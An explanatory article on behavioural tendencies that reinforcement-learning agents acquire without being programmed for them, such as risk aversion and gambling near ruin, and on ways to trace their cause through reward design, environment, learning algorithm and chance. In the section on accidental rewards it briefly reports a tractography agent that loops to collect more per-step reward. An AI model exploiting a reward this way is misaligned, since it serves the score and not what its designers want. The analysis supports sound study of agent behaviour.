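# Behavioural tendencies that reinforcement-learning agents acquire without being given them, and how to find their cause

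## What counts as a tendency that nobody specified

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use this method to train game players, robots and chatbots. Programs trained this way often pick up tendencies that appear nowhere in their instructions. Some avoid risk, some gamble when they are close to failing, and some wait when they could act. Anyone who wants to remove such a tendency, or to know whether it will appear in another setting, first has to find its cause.

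Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, describe a task with two levers that is simple enough to introduce all the vocabulary. Lever A always pays 0, and lever B pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. The *agent* is the program that pulls the levers. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that determines the results of its actions, which here means the levers, their payouts, and the rule that stops the game after, say, 100 pulls. An *episode* is one complete game. The *reward function* is the designer's rule for giving each outcome a number, which here is simply the payout. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because the situation never changes in this task, a fixed policy is just the probability of pulling B.

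Two further terms deal with the future. The *value function* gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a given state. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value at the start of an episode is therefore the average, over all the ways the episode could go, of

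r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the first pull, r₁ from the second, and so on. Lever A averages 0. Lever B averages ½(+1) + ½(−1), which is also 0. So the value is 0 for every policy and every discount factor. The levers differ only in spread: a hundred pulls of A give exactly 0, while a hundred pulls of B give 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Nothing in the objective counts spread.

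An agent with this objective has no reason to favour either lever, but Haupt and Narayanan proved that a standard learning algorithm called ε-greedy comes to pull A with a probability that approaches one. The algorithm keeps a running average of the reward from each lever, usually pulls the lever with the higher average, and occasionally pulls one at random. It drifts to A because, after a run of low rewards from B, it rarely tries B. The agent looks risk-averse to an observer, and Haupt and Narayanan write that this aversion "emerges without being explicitly specified by the algorithm designer".

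A single agent that always pulls A loses no reward on average, so it may only have broken a tie. The finding is interesting because ε-greedy breaks the tie the same way nearly every time. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan also found that agents kept favouring the safe option for a long time after the risky one was given a slightly higher average, which reduced the agents' reward.

### What the designer does set

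Even if nobody specified the aversion, the designer specified many other things. Even for a two-lever task, the designer chooses the reward function, the discount factor, the rule for ending an episode, the learning algorithm, the network or table that stores what the agent has learned, and the situations in which it trains. People usually read only the reward function as a statement of what the designer wants, and treat the other choices as engineering.

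Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind researchers distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the blueprint the designer actually uses) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). In these terms, an unspecified tendency is one that appears in the system's behaviour but is not itself written into the design specification. However, some parts of the design specification shape behaviour even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

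The discount factor, γ, is the clearest case. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out that the designer supplies it, not the task, just as the designer decides whether the agent should maximise a discounted sum, an undiscounted sum or an average per step. They give the example of an agent in a landscape with small gold nuggets nearby and larger ones further off. Suppose a nugget worth 1 is two steps away, a nugget worth 3 is ten steps away, and the agent has time for only one. At γ = 0.9 the near nugget is worth 0.81 and the far one about 1.05, so the agent goes to the far one. At γ = 0.8 the values are 0.64 and about 0.32, so it takes the near one. An observer would call the second agent impatient. Vamplew and colleagues regard the choice of γ as a definition of what the user values, though designers seldom present it as one, and they add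 that the user cannot easily see its effect without training another agent with a different γ.

Engineers often choose the discount factor, γ, for reasons unrelated to how patient they want the agent to be. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists two roles for it, keeping the total reward finite when a task has no end and shifting weight towards early rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that γ should ideally come from the task, but that a lower value generally makes performance more stable with neural networks, so practitioners lower it even when the objective involves no discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, note that researchers have come to treat it as one more setting to tune. Whatever the reason for choosing it, γ still affects how the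 agent behaves. Fedus and colleagues show that discounting by a constant γ is equivalent to assuming a known, constant risk that the episode will stop, with γ as the probability of surviving each step. An engineer who sets γ = 0.9 to stabilise training therefore also gets an agent that plans as if each step had a 10% chance of ending the episode.

A tendency can be specified to different degrees. It is most fully specified when it is written into the objective, as with a penalty for variance. Whoever chose the discount factor knew roughly that it trades near-term reward against later reward, but was thinking about something else. The rule that ends an episode may be there only so that the simulation can restart. Nobody has any view about the *seed*, the random starting point of a training run.

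For an investigator, the useful question is whether anyone chose part of the design in order to get a behaviour and, if not, which part produces it. In a strict sense, whoever wrote the design specified everything except chance, since the agent's behaviour follows from the two together. But they may not have foreseen the behaviour, just as a person can write down axioms without having any idea of a theorem that follows from them.

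### Five candidate causes

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's behaviour comes from both the system's design and the setting it acts in, and that studying only architecture and weights will miss part of the explanation. The paper is a survey that also proposes a research programme, and most of its cases are language models, but the example of the two levers supports its argument. An agent that keeps pulling lever A could be doing so for at least five different reasons, which look alike from the outside.

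A tendency may be a *programmed preference*, a disposition that someone wrote into the objective on purpose, which can be checked by reading the objective. One established way to program a preference is to subtract a multiple of the variance, which leaves A at 0 and puts B below it. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a family of methods that alter the rewards or the probabilities before the agent averages them. If losses count double, for instance, B averages −0.5. Other methods, such as the one in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), have the agent optimise a risk measure, which typically counts only the worst results. For a single pull of B, the worst tenth of results are all −1.

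A second possibility is that the reward favours A by accident. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for every pull that finishes quickly, and lever A has the lighter spring. A now earns more reward for a reason unrelated to risk. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) discusses a real instance. Tractography reconstructs nerve-fibre paths from brain scans. An agent tracing a path collects reward at each step until it leaves the white matter, so it may loop around inside to collect more. A language model can acquire a verbal habit in a similar way. To check for this cause, the investigator works out how much reward each term of the reward function gives the behaviour, then retrains without the suspect term.

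An *environmental incentive* favours a behaviour through its consequences, without any change to the reward function. Adding 1 to every payout, so that A always pays 1 and B pays 2 or 0, favours neither lever, since their averages are still equal. But suppose a payout of 0 also ends the episode. Over ten pulls, an agent that sticks to A collects 10, while one that sticks to B collects about 2 on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), because each pull has an even chance of being the last. Caution is now much the better policy, although the reward function is the same. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse the general form of this problem in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agents hold a budget that rises and falls with the rewards, and they must stop when it reaches zero. A budget of zero is thus an *absorbing state*, one that the agent cannot leave.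 The objective includes no preference for or against risk, but the best policy becomes cautious in some circumstances and reckless in others. To find the cause of such a tendency, the investigator calculates which policy earns most under the stated reward, then changes the ending rule and trains new agents (a *retraining test*). Placing the old agent, without further training, in a setting where the rule no longer applies (a *transfer test*) instead shows whether the caution outlasts the incentive.

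If the reward and the environment are both neutral, the learner itself may be the cause. An *algorithm effect* is a tendency that comes from how the agent learns and that a different learner in the same task would not show. The drift of ε-greedy towards A is an example, which can be checked by keeping the levers the same and changing the learner. Haupt and Narayanan changed how ε-greedy estimates the value of each lever, and under suitable conditions the drift disappeared.

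The remaining explanation is *chance*. An agent might try each of two levers once, then always choose whichever gave more reward. If its one pull of B wins, it stays on B; if it loses, it stays on A. Any single run shows a firm preference, but there is none across many runs, because half the agents end up on each lever. Only repeating the training with different random seeds reveals this. If 19 or more of 20 such agents settled on A, chance would be a poor explanation, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 19 heads only about once in 50,000 attempts.

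These causes can overlap. The looping tractography agents benefit from both a reward that accrues at each step and the rule about where a path ends, so their looping could be classed as a result of accidental reward or environmental incentive. The classification matters little, because an engineer could stop the looping by changing either the reward or the rule.

More importantly, causes can combine to produce a tendency. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example in which agents cross a grid with obstacles to reach a goal, and some are programmed to dislike volatile rewards. A risk-neutral agent takes a narrow corridor to the goal, but strongly risk-averse agents try to go straight into an obstacle. If they wandered safely along the edge for the full 35 steps, they would usually lose 35 points, and more in an unlucky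 episode. Hitting the obstacle loses the same 35 points at once and ends the episode, which removes any further uncertainty. The behaviour depends on the programmed aversion, the penalty for wandering and the rule that a collision ends the episode, so an investigator who had read only the objective would have predicted that the agents would avoid obstacles.

One cause can also mask another. In the tractography study, a grid search selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 for most agents, below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The study hypothesises that these agents may avoid looping because they value later reward too little to accept the temporary loss that looping brings. If so, the task still rewarded looping by accident, and the low discount factor stopped agents from pursuing that reward, though nobody had chosen it as a safeguard.

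### Whether "preference" is the right word

Haupt and Narayanan call the agent's lean towards lever A an "emergent preference", though the program only stores two averages and compares them. The term fits a definition common in economics. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains that economics often treats preference simply as choice between options, an approach called *revealed preference* that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. By that standard, repeatedly choosing A over B is enough to count as preferring A.

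The objection is that an agent's choices can be misleading about their cause. Suppose that after some bad luck the learner has recorded an average of −0.2 for B, against 0 for A. It now pulls A, as would any risk-neutral agent with those two estimates. On this account, the learner chooses A because its estimate for B is wrong, not because it dislikes risk. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that an agent with a systematic bias may repeatedly fail to choose an option it prefers, and an observer may then conclude that it does not prefer that option. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) goes further and argues that no simple procedure can split behaviour into what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. With a two-lever learner, one can at least open the program and read the averages, but doing the same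 with a large network is much harder.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers experiments that give language models economists' tests of consistent choice, and finds that the results vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the subject. The classical theory behind these tests assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. With a language model, the prompt stands in for the budget and the generated text for the purchase, and it is unclear how much of the theory still applies.

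The best reply is that one can use the word for a pattern of choice without claiming anything about inner states. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do this openly, noting that they use their terms for risk to characterise behaviour and that these terms do not exactly match the usual theoretical notions, which depend on the curvature of a utility function. This seems acceptable, but a pattern recorded in one setting supports few predictions about another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect nobody can forecast from investors' past trades without knowing what the investors want. A similar test with the levers would be to correct the learner's estimate of B and hold it at 0. An agent that really disliked variance would keep pulling A, while one that had only been mistaken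 would have no reason to. Until someone has run such a test, the safer word is *disposition*, meaning a stable and measurable tendency in an agent's choices or their timing.

Researchers define even the behavioural terms differently. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent risk-neutral if no available action has a higher expected reward than the one it picks. An agent that always pulls A meets this definition, because B is no better on average. Haupt and Narayanan require a risk-neutral algorithm to choose equally good actions equally often in the long run, so by their definition the same agent is as risk-averse as possible.

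## Measuring the tendency before explaining it

Because both levers give the same average reward, the two definitions disagree about the agent that always pulls lever A. An investigator learns more by changing the levers' rewards and recording how much the agent gives up to keep the safe option. The investigator can then compare this amount across agents and environments.

### Finding the point of indifference

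Suppose lever B still pays +1 or −1, but lever A now pays a fixed amount c, and the investigator tries different values of c. Almost any agent pulls A when c is near +1 and B when c is near −1. At some value in between, the agent pulls each lever half the time. That value is the *certainty equivalent*, which *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) defines as the guaranteed amount an agent would accept instead of taking the risk. The *risk premium* is the gamble's average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, so an agent that is indifferent at c = −0.2 has a premium of 0.2. The premium is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and negative for a risk-seeking one.

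This helps interpret an agent that always pulls A when both levers average 0. If it switches to B as soon as c falls to −0.01, it was only breaking a tie. If it still pulls A at c = −0.3, it is losing reward by staying with the safe lever. This could be because it is averse to spread in rewards or because its estimate of B's average is too low.

The investigator can test a fixed series of values for c or adjust c after each choice. *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically "Offloads" Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, a study of human volunteers, describes the second method. The sure amount goes down after the volunteer chooses it and up after the volunteer chooses the lottery, so the offers approach the amount at which the volunteer is indifferent between the two.

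The agent also needs a way to detect lever A's current reward. A language model can read it in the prompt, and an agent with memory can discover it by trying both levers during an episode. An agent that can do neither acts only on the rewards it was trained with, so testing each value of c requires training new agents. The resulting curve describes the training procedure rather than any single agent.

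*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used a ladder of choices between a gamble and a sure amount to test language models. The gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chance, an average of 10, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. Each model faced each choice 50 times. A model's score is the estimated sure amount at which it stops taking the gamble. A risk-neutral model values the gamble and a sure 10 equally, so it scores about 9.5 if it takes the sure amount at that tie and about 10.5 if it takes the gamble. Two models whose scores differ by one token may therefore have the same attitude to risk.

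Position can distort the result too. An agent that tends to press the left lever looks cautious whenever the safe lever is on the left. To correct for this, experimenters can swap the positions and labels, measure again, and average the two results. The difference between the results shows the size of the side bias. When Mikaelson and colleagues swapped the order of the options, Claude Opus 5's indifference point moved by 0.95 tokens. It moved by 1.46 tokens when they changed whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. Neither change moved GPT-5.6 Sol's indifference point.

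An agent that has not learned what rewards the options give may choose at random, which looks like indifference. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports a check for this in two monkeys choosing between a safe amount of juice and a gamble. The experimenters set the safe amount equal to either the gamble's lower outcome or its higher one. The gamble is the better choice in the first case and the safe amount in the second, whatever the monkey's attitude to risk, because the gamble never gives less than its lower outcome or more than its higher one. Both monkeys chose correctly. The same check for the levers uses c = −1 and c = +1.

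A premium measured at one size of gamble may not hold at another. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered gambles in dollars, with averages from $10 to $10 million. Over that range, the premium of Claude Opus 5 rose from about 5% of the average to about 15%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to about 8%, although the token test had found GPT-5.6 Sol almost exactly neutral. They add that a premium reflects both attitude to risk and how useful more of the good is. These are also hard to separate in a reinforcement-learning agent if the test offers gambles over something other than reward. For example, a robot that earns no extra reward once its battery is full may turn down a gamble that could overfill it, even if it is not averse to risk.

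Some tests offer several options instead of a ladder. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes choices in which a moderate, fairly likely payoff is best for an agent with a chosen degree of risk aversion. A much larger but unlikely payoff suits a risk-neutral agent, and a smaller but more likely one suits an overly cautious agent. A wrong answer shows whether the agent is too bold or too cautious, but not by how much.

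### Testing the method on agents with a known setting

One way to check a measurement is to try it on agents programmed with a known attitude to risk. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind built such agents in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Model-free agents learn from outcomes without building a model of the environment.

An ordinary learner keeps an estimate v of what an option is worth. After an outcome x, it moves v by a small fraction α of the surprise, x − v. Delétang and colleagues multiply that step by a factor that depends on the surprise and on a risk parameter β:

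v ← v + 2α · σ(β(x − v)) · (x − v), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At β = 0 the factor 2σ is always 1, which gives the ordinary rule. At β = −1 it is about 0.54 for a surprise of +1 and 1.46 for a surprise of −1. Bad surprises therefore count for more, and the estimate settles below the true average. For lever B, it would settle around −0.56 instead of 0. Delétang and colleagues proved that when payouts follow a normal distribution, the estimate balances at the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

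The agents first trained in a grid where reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, each step in water brought a penalty of 1, and wind pushed the agent in a random direction half the time. Risk-averse agents, those with negative β, took a long route away from the water, and agents with positive β took the shortest route, which ran beside it. Time spent in the water rose steadily with β, while average return was highest at β = 0. The most risk-averse agent sometimes failed to reach the goal.

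The lever experiment measured the premium directly. One lever gave a fixed reward, and the other gave a random reward with a variance of 0.5. Each episode had new rewards and lasted 20 pulls, so the agents had time to learn what each lever gave. Delétang and colleagues trained five agents, with β set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and randomised the position of the fixed-reward lever. They then recorded the choice on the twentieth pull for a grid of reward combinations, using 30 seeds for each.

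A risk-neutral agent switches levers when the sure payoff equals the risky lever's mean. For a single pull, the formula predicts that an agent with β = −1 switches when the sure payoff is 0.25 below that mean, and an agent with β = 1 when it is 0.25 above. In the experiment, the sure payoffs at which agents chose almost evenly did mostly move from below the mean to above it as β rose. However, the agents at −1 and −0.5 also made mixed choices over a large range of payoffs. This range seemed to depend only on the risky lever, and Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation for it. The agent at 0 looked slightly risk-averse, which the researchers believe came from random exploration during training, though they report no test of this.

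An investigator can use these five agents as a scale for an unexplained lean towards the safe lever. A new agent might, for instance, be about as cautious as the agent at −0.5, though the comparison holds only if it was trained and tested in the same way. The baseline should be neutral agents trained in the same set-up, not the diagonal, because the agent with no programmed aversion is already slightly below the diagonal. Several neutral agents are needed because Delétang and colleagues appear to have trained only one agent per setting. If so, the 30 seeds are repeated episodes with the same agent, and the slight aversion at 0 could be due to chance in one training run.

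Exploration can easily make an agent look risk-averse. Suppose a corridor leads to a goal worth 1, and on each of its six steps an exploring agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal random move. It survives with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so an agent that only maximises its average reward will prefer a sure 0.8. An observer who knows that the corridor is harmless without random moves will infer that the agent is willing to give up at least 0.2 in reward to avoid risk. Switching exploration off for the test removes the random moves, but the agent may keep avoiding the corridor because it learned to do so while exploring.

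### A battery of tests

Levers measure only one kind of tendency. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2027) presents a battery of small grid worlds, each meant to isolate a different tendency. In the approach-avoidance world, a goal worth 1 lies behind a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 0.15 lies the same distance away along a clear path, so a shorter walk cannot explain the agent's choice. Another world puts a penalised tile on the short route to the goal and offers a long detour. A third has a tile opposite the goal that gives a bonus repeatedly, and another corridor tests patience.

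Prasad created each variant by adding one term to the agents' reward, at four strengths, and named it after a psychological disorder. He fixed the main measures before running the experiments, trained 10 agents per setting (30 for "anxiety"), and tested each for 40 episodes. The table gives his results for six variants.

| Prasad's label | Term added to the reward | Measure | Without the term | At full strength |
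|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Share choosing the threatened goal | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| OCD | Bonus for revisiting a checkpoint, halved each time | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Cost for each forward step | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Addiction | Bonus for being on a "drug" tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.76 |
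| PTSD | Penalty on one tile | Distance from the tile | 2.20 | 5.76 |

All six measures moved in the expected direction. Prasad also checked whether any penalty of the same size would produce avoidance. When he shuffled the "anxiety" penalty so that it no longer tracked the threats, the avoidance largely disappeared. In another experiment, he removed the added terms and continued training. The "mania", "OCD" and "addiction" behaviours stopped, but the "anxiety" agents chose the threatened goal only 20% of the time. That figure comes from just five agents.

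The 0.73 in the first row needs careful interpretation because the threatened goal gives a reward of 1 and the safe goal gives 0.15. The unmodified agents completed the task every time, so always choosing the threatened goal would have given them about 1 per episode. Their actual choices gave them about 0.77 (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.15), before any discounting. They were already giving up reward, so they are a poor neutral baseline. The 0.73 also isn't enough to calculate a premium, because it describes choices at a single ratio of rewards. To find a premium, an investigator would raise the safe goal's reward from 0.15 towards 1, train new agents at each value, and look for the point where they choose the two goals equally often.

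Agents with a bonus for exploring new situations always chose the threatened goal. This made them look the boldest, but that choice also earned the most reward. In a different world with a gap in a wall of lava, the same bonus led agents into the lava, and they succeeded only 6% of the time. In both worlds, an observer could mistake novelty-seeking for an attraction to danger.

A test can also miss an effect if the behaviour is already at its limit. Prasad repeated the "anxiety" experiment in a three-dimensional world where the unmodified agents already took the safe route every time. The penalty could not make agents take that route more often, so the lack of any effect is no evidence about the penalty.

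The clinical names imply more than these tests show. The "depressed" agent stands still because each step forward carries a penalty of up to 0.1. At 0.1 per step, the penalty for walking more than ten steps exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Prasad calls the variants computational analogies and acknowledges that nobody has validated the labels against human or animal behaviour. "Stopped moving forward" describes the finding better because it does not suggest a cause.

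### Repeating the training

Even a careful measurement of one agent may apply only to that agent. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot three times with the same algorithm on the same task. One policy started with a small hop, another started by walking, and the third started with a medium hop and then a larger jump. The policies performed well, so their scores would not have revealed the difference.

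Testing one agent for longer does not show whether other training runs would produce the same tendency. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for a measure of behavioural dependence in three training runs with the same reward. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so an investigator with only the second agent would have confidently reported the opposite of what the other two showed.

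Averages over many runs can also mislead. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the results of 50 seeds separately and finds that one learner's runs fall into two groups, a dense cluster with low returns and a broad spread with higher ones. There may be a similar split in Prasad's "anxiety" results. At the weakest penalty, agents chose the threatened goal 0.43 of the time, with a 95% interval of ±0.18. Both figures match what one would get if 13 of the 30 agents always chose it and 17 never did. The results at the next two penalty strengths fit 6 and 3 agents out of 30 always choosing it. If the agents did split this way, a stronger penalty increased the number that avoided the lava altogether, rather than making each agent gradually more timid.

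### Agents with more than one choice to make

In a larger environment, the investigator may not know in advance which choice to measure. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue for studying agents in such environments the way biologists study animals. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with lakes, predators and food that runs out, and the agent sees only the squares near it. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half.

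Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded every step and traced the agents' paths. They sorted movement by step length and turning angle into short-, medium- and long-range modes, and found that the short-range mode clustered around food while the medium-range mode often coincided with predators. They also fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents about which food patch to revisit. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. The regression predicted these choices only modestly better than guessing, so these factors leave much about them unexplained.

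The agents first explored in widening loops and then returned to known food patches by direct routes, although they had no built-in map or planner. Reward curves alone would not have shown this. Several behaviours also changed suddenly about 20,000 updates into training. However, according to the listed settings, the researchers pruned connections from the network at step 20,000, so the change may not come from learning alone.

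Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the planning-like behaviour as emergent, but part of their evidence depends on an extra training objective they gave the agents, which was to predict their own position. With this objective, the researchers could use the network's internal state to estimate where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. Without it, the estimates were no better than chance and performance in large arenas dropped, but the agents' movement patterns changed little. The habit of returning to food patches therefore does not seem to depend on the extra objective, although the network's record of position does.

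## Calculating what the task already rewards: caution and gambling near ruin

A tendency may simply be the best way to earn the stated reward. An investigator can check this without training anything by writing down the task's states, actions, consequences and rewards, then calculating which policy earns the most on average. The calculation has no term for or against risk, so it describes a risk-neutral agent. If the best policy is cautious, the task already rewards caution; otherwise, the investigator has to look for another cause. Most tasks are too large to solve exactly, but the investigator can often solve a smaller model that keeps the suspected feature.

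### The Bellman equation

The calculation rests on the *Bellman equation*. In words, a state is worth what the best action there earns immediately, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. Murphy notes that only the optimal value function satisfies this equation, so solving it also gives the best policy, which is to take the action with the highest total in each state.

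Suppose again that lever A always pays 1, lever B pays 2 or 0 with equal chance, and a payout of 0 ends the episode. Let V be the value of the pulls that remain after this one, with no discounting. Then A is worth 1 + V, and B is worth ½(2 + V) + ½(0), or 1 + ½V. On the last pull, V is 0 and the levers are worth the same. On every earlier pull, A is better by ½V, so the advantage of caution grows with the number of pulls left.

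This method starts at the last step and works backwards. If a task has no last step, the investigator can use *value iteration*, which means guessing a value for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeating with the results until the values stop changing.

Taking a risk can be the best policy even when it could lead to a disastrous absorbing state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action earns 0. The risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to a state that gives a reward of −10 per step. That state is worth −10/(1 − 0.9), or −100. Always taking the risk is worth V = 1 + 0.9(0.99V − 0.01 × 100), which gives V ≈ 0.92, so a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. With a programmed aversion to risk, the risky action's value falls to about −47.6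 and the agent chooses the safe action. The reward and the environment alone would therefore not explain caution in this task. The margin is narrow, however, because a 1.2% chance of disaster would make the risk-neutral agent choose the safe action too.

### One agent, two environments

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, applies the Bellman equation to an agent whose state is a single number S, such as a bank balance, that measures its distance from ruin. The reward at each step is the change in S, and the discount factor is 0.95. If S falls to zero or below, the agent is permanently ruined, and the model assigns this state a fixed negative value.

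In Chen's growth environment, the safe action adds 1 to S. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, so it gains 5.1 on average. Ruin has a value of −100. The best policy is to play safe in the 30 states nearest ruin and gamble everywhere else, although an agent that compared only the immediate averages would always gamble.

The reason is easiest to see at a particular state, such as S = 7. A win there would take the agent to S = 31, just outside the cautious zone, which is worth about 61. The gamble is therefore worth

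0.65 × (24 + 0.95 × 61) + 0.35 × (−30 − 0.95 × 100) ≈ 9.5

The agent could instead take 24 safe steps to reach the same state. After discounting, those steps earn about 14 and the 61 at the end is worth about 18, for a total of 32. The safe route is therefore worth more than three times as much as the gamble. The agent gambles only when a single loss cannot ruin it, as at S = 31, where a loss leaves it at 1 and it can climb back.

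In the decline environment, both actions lose on average. The safe action subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The safe action now loses less per step on average, but the best policy gambles in the 16 states nearest ruin, where the safe action leads to ruin on the next step.

Chen sets the value of ruin at −100,000 in this environment. At S = 10, the safe action is worth −16 − 95,000, or about −95,000. The gamble is worth about −87,000, because a win takes the agent to S = 40 and delays ruin by several steps. Ruin is certain in the long run under any policy, so delay helps only because the discount factor makes a later penalty count for less.

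### What the ruin penalty contributes

S does not determine how bad ruin should be. Chen set the value of ruin to −100 in one environment and −100,000 in the other, so it is worth checking whether the two zones would still appear with other values.

The growth result holds for most choices of the ruin penalty. An agent that plays safe up to S = 30 and gambles above it never reaches ruin, because no loss from above 30 takes it to zero. The penalty is therefore never part of its total reward, and only has to be large enough to deter gambling at S = 30 or below. If ruin were worth 0, gambling at S = 7 would be worth about 43, more than the 32 from playing safe, so the agent would gamble there. Solving the equation for other penalties shows that any penalty worse than about −32 gives the same 30 cautious states.

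The decline result is more sensitive to the value of ruin. In the 16 states nearest ruin, gambling loses 2 more than the safe action on average but gives a 40% chance of continuing. Continuing, however, brings further losses. An agent that lost 16 at every step forever would have a value of −16/(1 − 0.95), or −320. If ruin is worth more than that, it is better than continuing, so the agent has no reason to delay it. By the same calculation, the agent gambles next to ruin only when ruin is worth less than about −357. If ruin were worth −100, as in the growth environment, the agent would play safe in all 16 states.

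Chen reports that the states nearest ruin were gambling states in all 69 decline environments tested. This can hold in general only if ruin is sufficiently worse than the decline before it. Bankruptcy might meet that condition for a firm losing money slowly, but the end of an episode in a simulator often carries no penalty. An investigator who applies Chen's result to such a simulator could predict the wrong behaviour.

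### The loss-sensitivity ratio

Chen also measures how much more a loss lowers the agent's value than a win raises it:

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − 30)] / [V(S + 24) − V(S)]

The symbol λ comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice under risk, in which people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Far from ruin in the growth environment, λ settles at about 2.23, even though every unit of reward counts equally.

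The figure follows from the Bellman equation in a few steps. Far from ruin, the agent always gambles, and its value approaches 5.1/(1 − 0.95), or 102. Let u(S) be the shortfall, 102 − V(S), which arises because losses may bring the agent back to the cautious zone. Substituting this into the equation cancels the constants and leaves

u(S) = 0.95 × [0.65 · u(S + 24) + 0.35 · u(S − 30)]

The shortfall shrinks by a steady factor as S grows. Call the factor z for a move of 24. A loss of 30 is 1.25 times as far in the other direction, so it multiplies the shortfall by z^(−1.25). Dividing both sides by u(S) gives

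1 = 0.95 × [0.65z + 0.35z^(−1.25)]

The solution between 0 and 1 is z ≈ 0.600, for which z^(−1.25) ≈ 1.893. The ratio is then

λ = (z^(−1.25) − 1)/(1 − z) = 0.893/0.400 ≈ 2.23

For other gambles, Chen's formula replaces 1.25 with r, the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, and uses the relevant win probability p and discount factor β:

λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z), where β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

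The value of ruin does not appear in this ratio. Chen varied that value in 12 configurations and found no effect on the ratio, as one would expect if the agent never reaches ruin. But Chen does not report whether those variations changed the width of the cautious or gambling zone, which is what an observer would see.

The ratio also predicts choices poorly. A person who weighed losses 2.23 times as heavily as gains would refuse this gamble, since 0.65 × 24 is 15.6 and 2.23 × 0.35 × 30 is about 23.4. The agent with the same ratio always accepts it when far from ruin, because both value differences in the ratio are close to zero there, while the gamble's immediate advantage over the safe action stays at 4.1. If an investigator offered this agent larger and larger sure gains, it would keep gambling until the sure gain reached almost 5.1, the gamble's expected value, so its risk premium would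 be close to zero.

The value of 2.23 is close to the human figure because of the numbers chosen. With equal wins and losses, the formula gives 1.55 for a win probability of 0.55, 2.14 for 0.65 and 4.34 for 0.80. Chen presents the model as an environment in which such patterns are optimal, and does not claim that it explains human behaviour.

### How widely the result holds

Chen solved 495 configurations of the model by value iteration, varying the payoffs, probabilities and discount factor. The formula had a median error of 0.14% on the 343 growth solutions used to test it. Adding random noise of up to half the size of a loss to each move left the cautious and gambling zones almost unchanged and shifted the ratio by at most 9.6%. These results make a numerical accident unlikely, but all 495 configurations are versions of one model with one resource and two actions.

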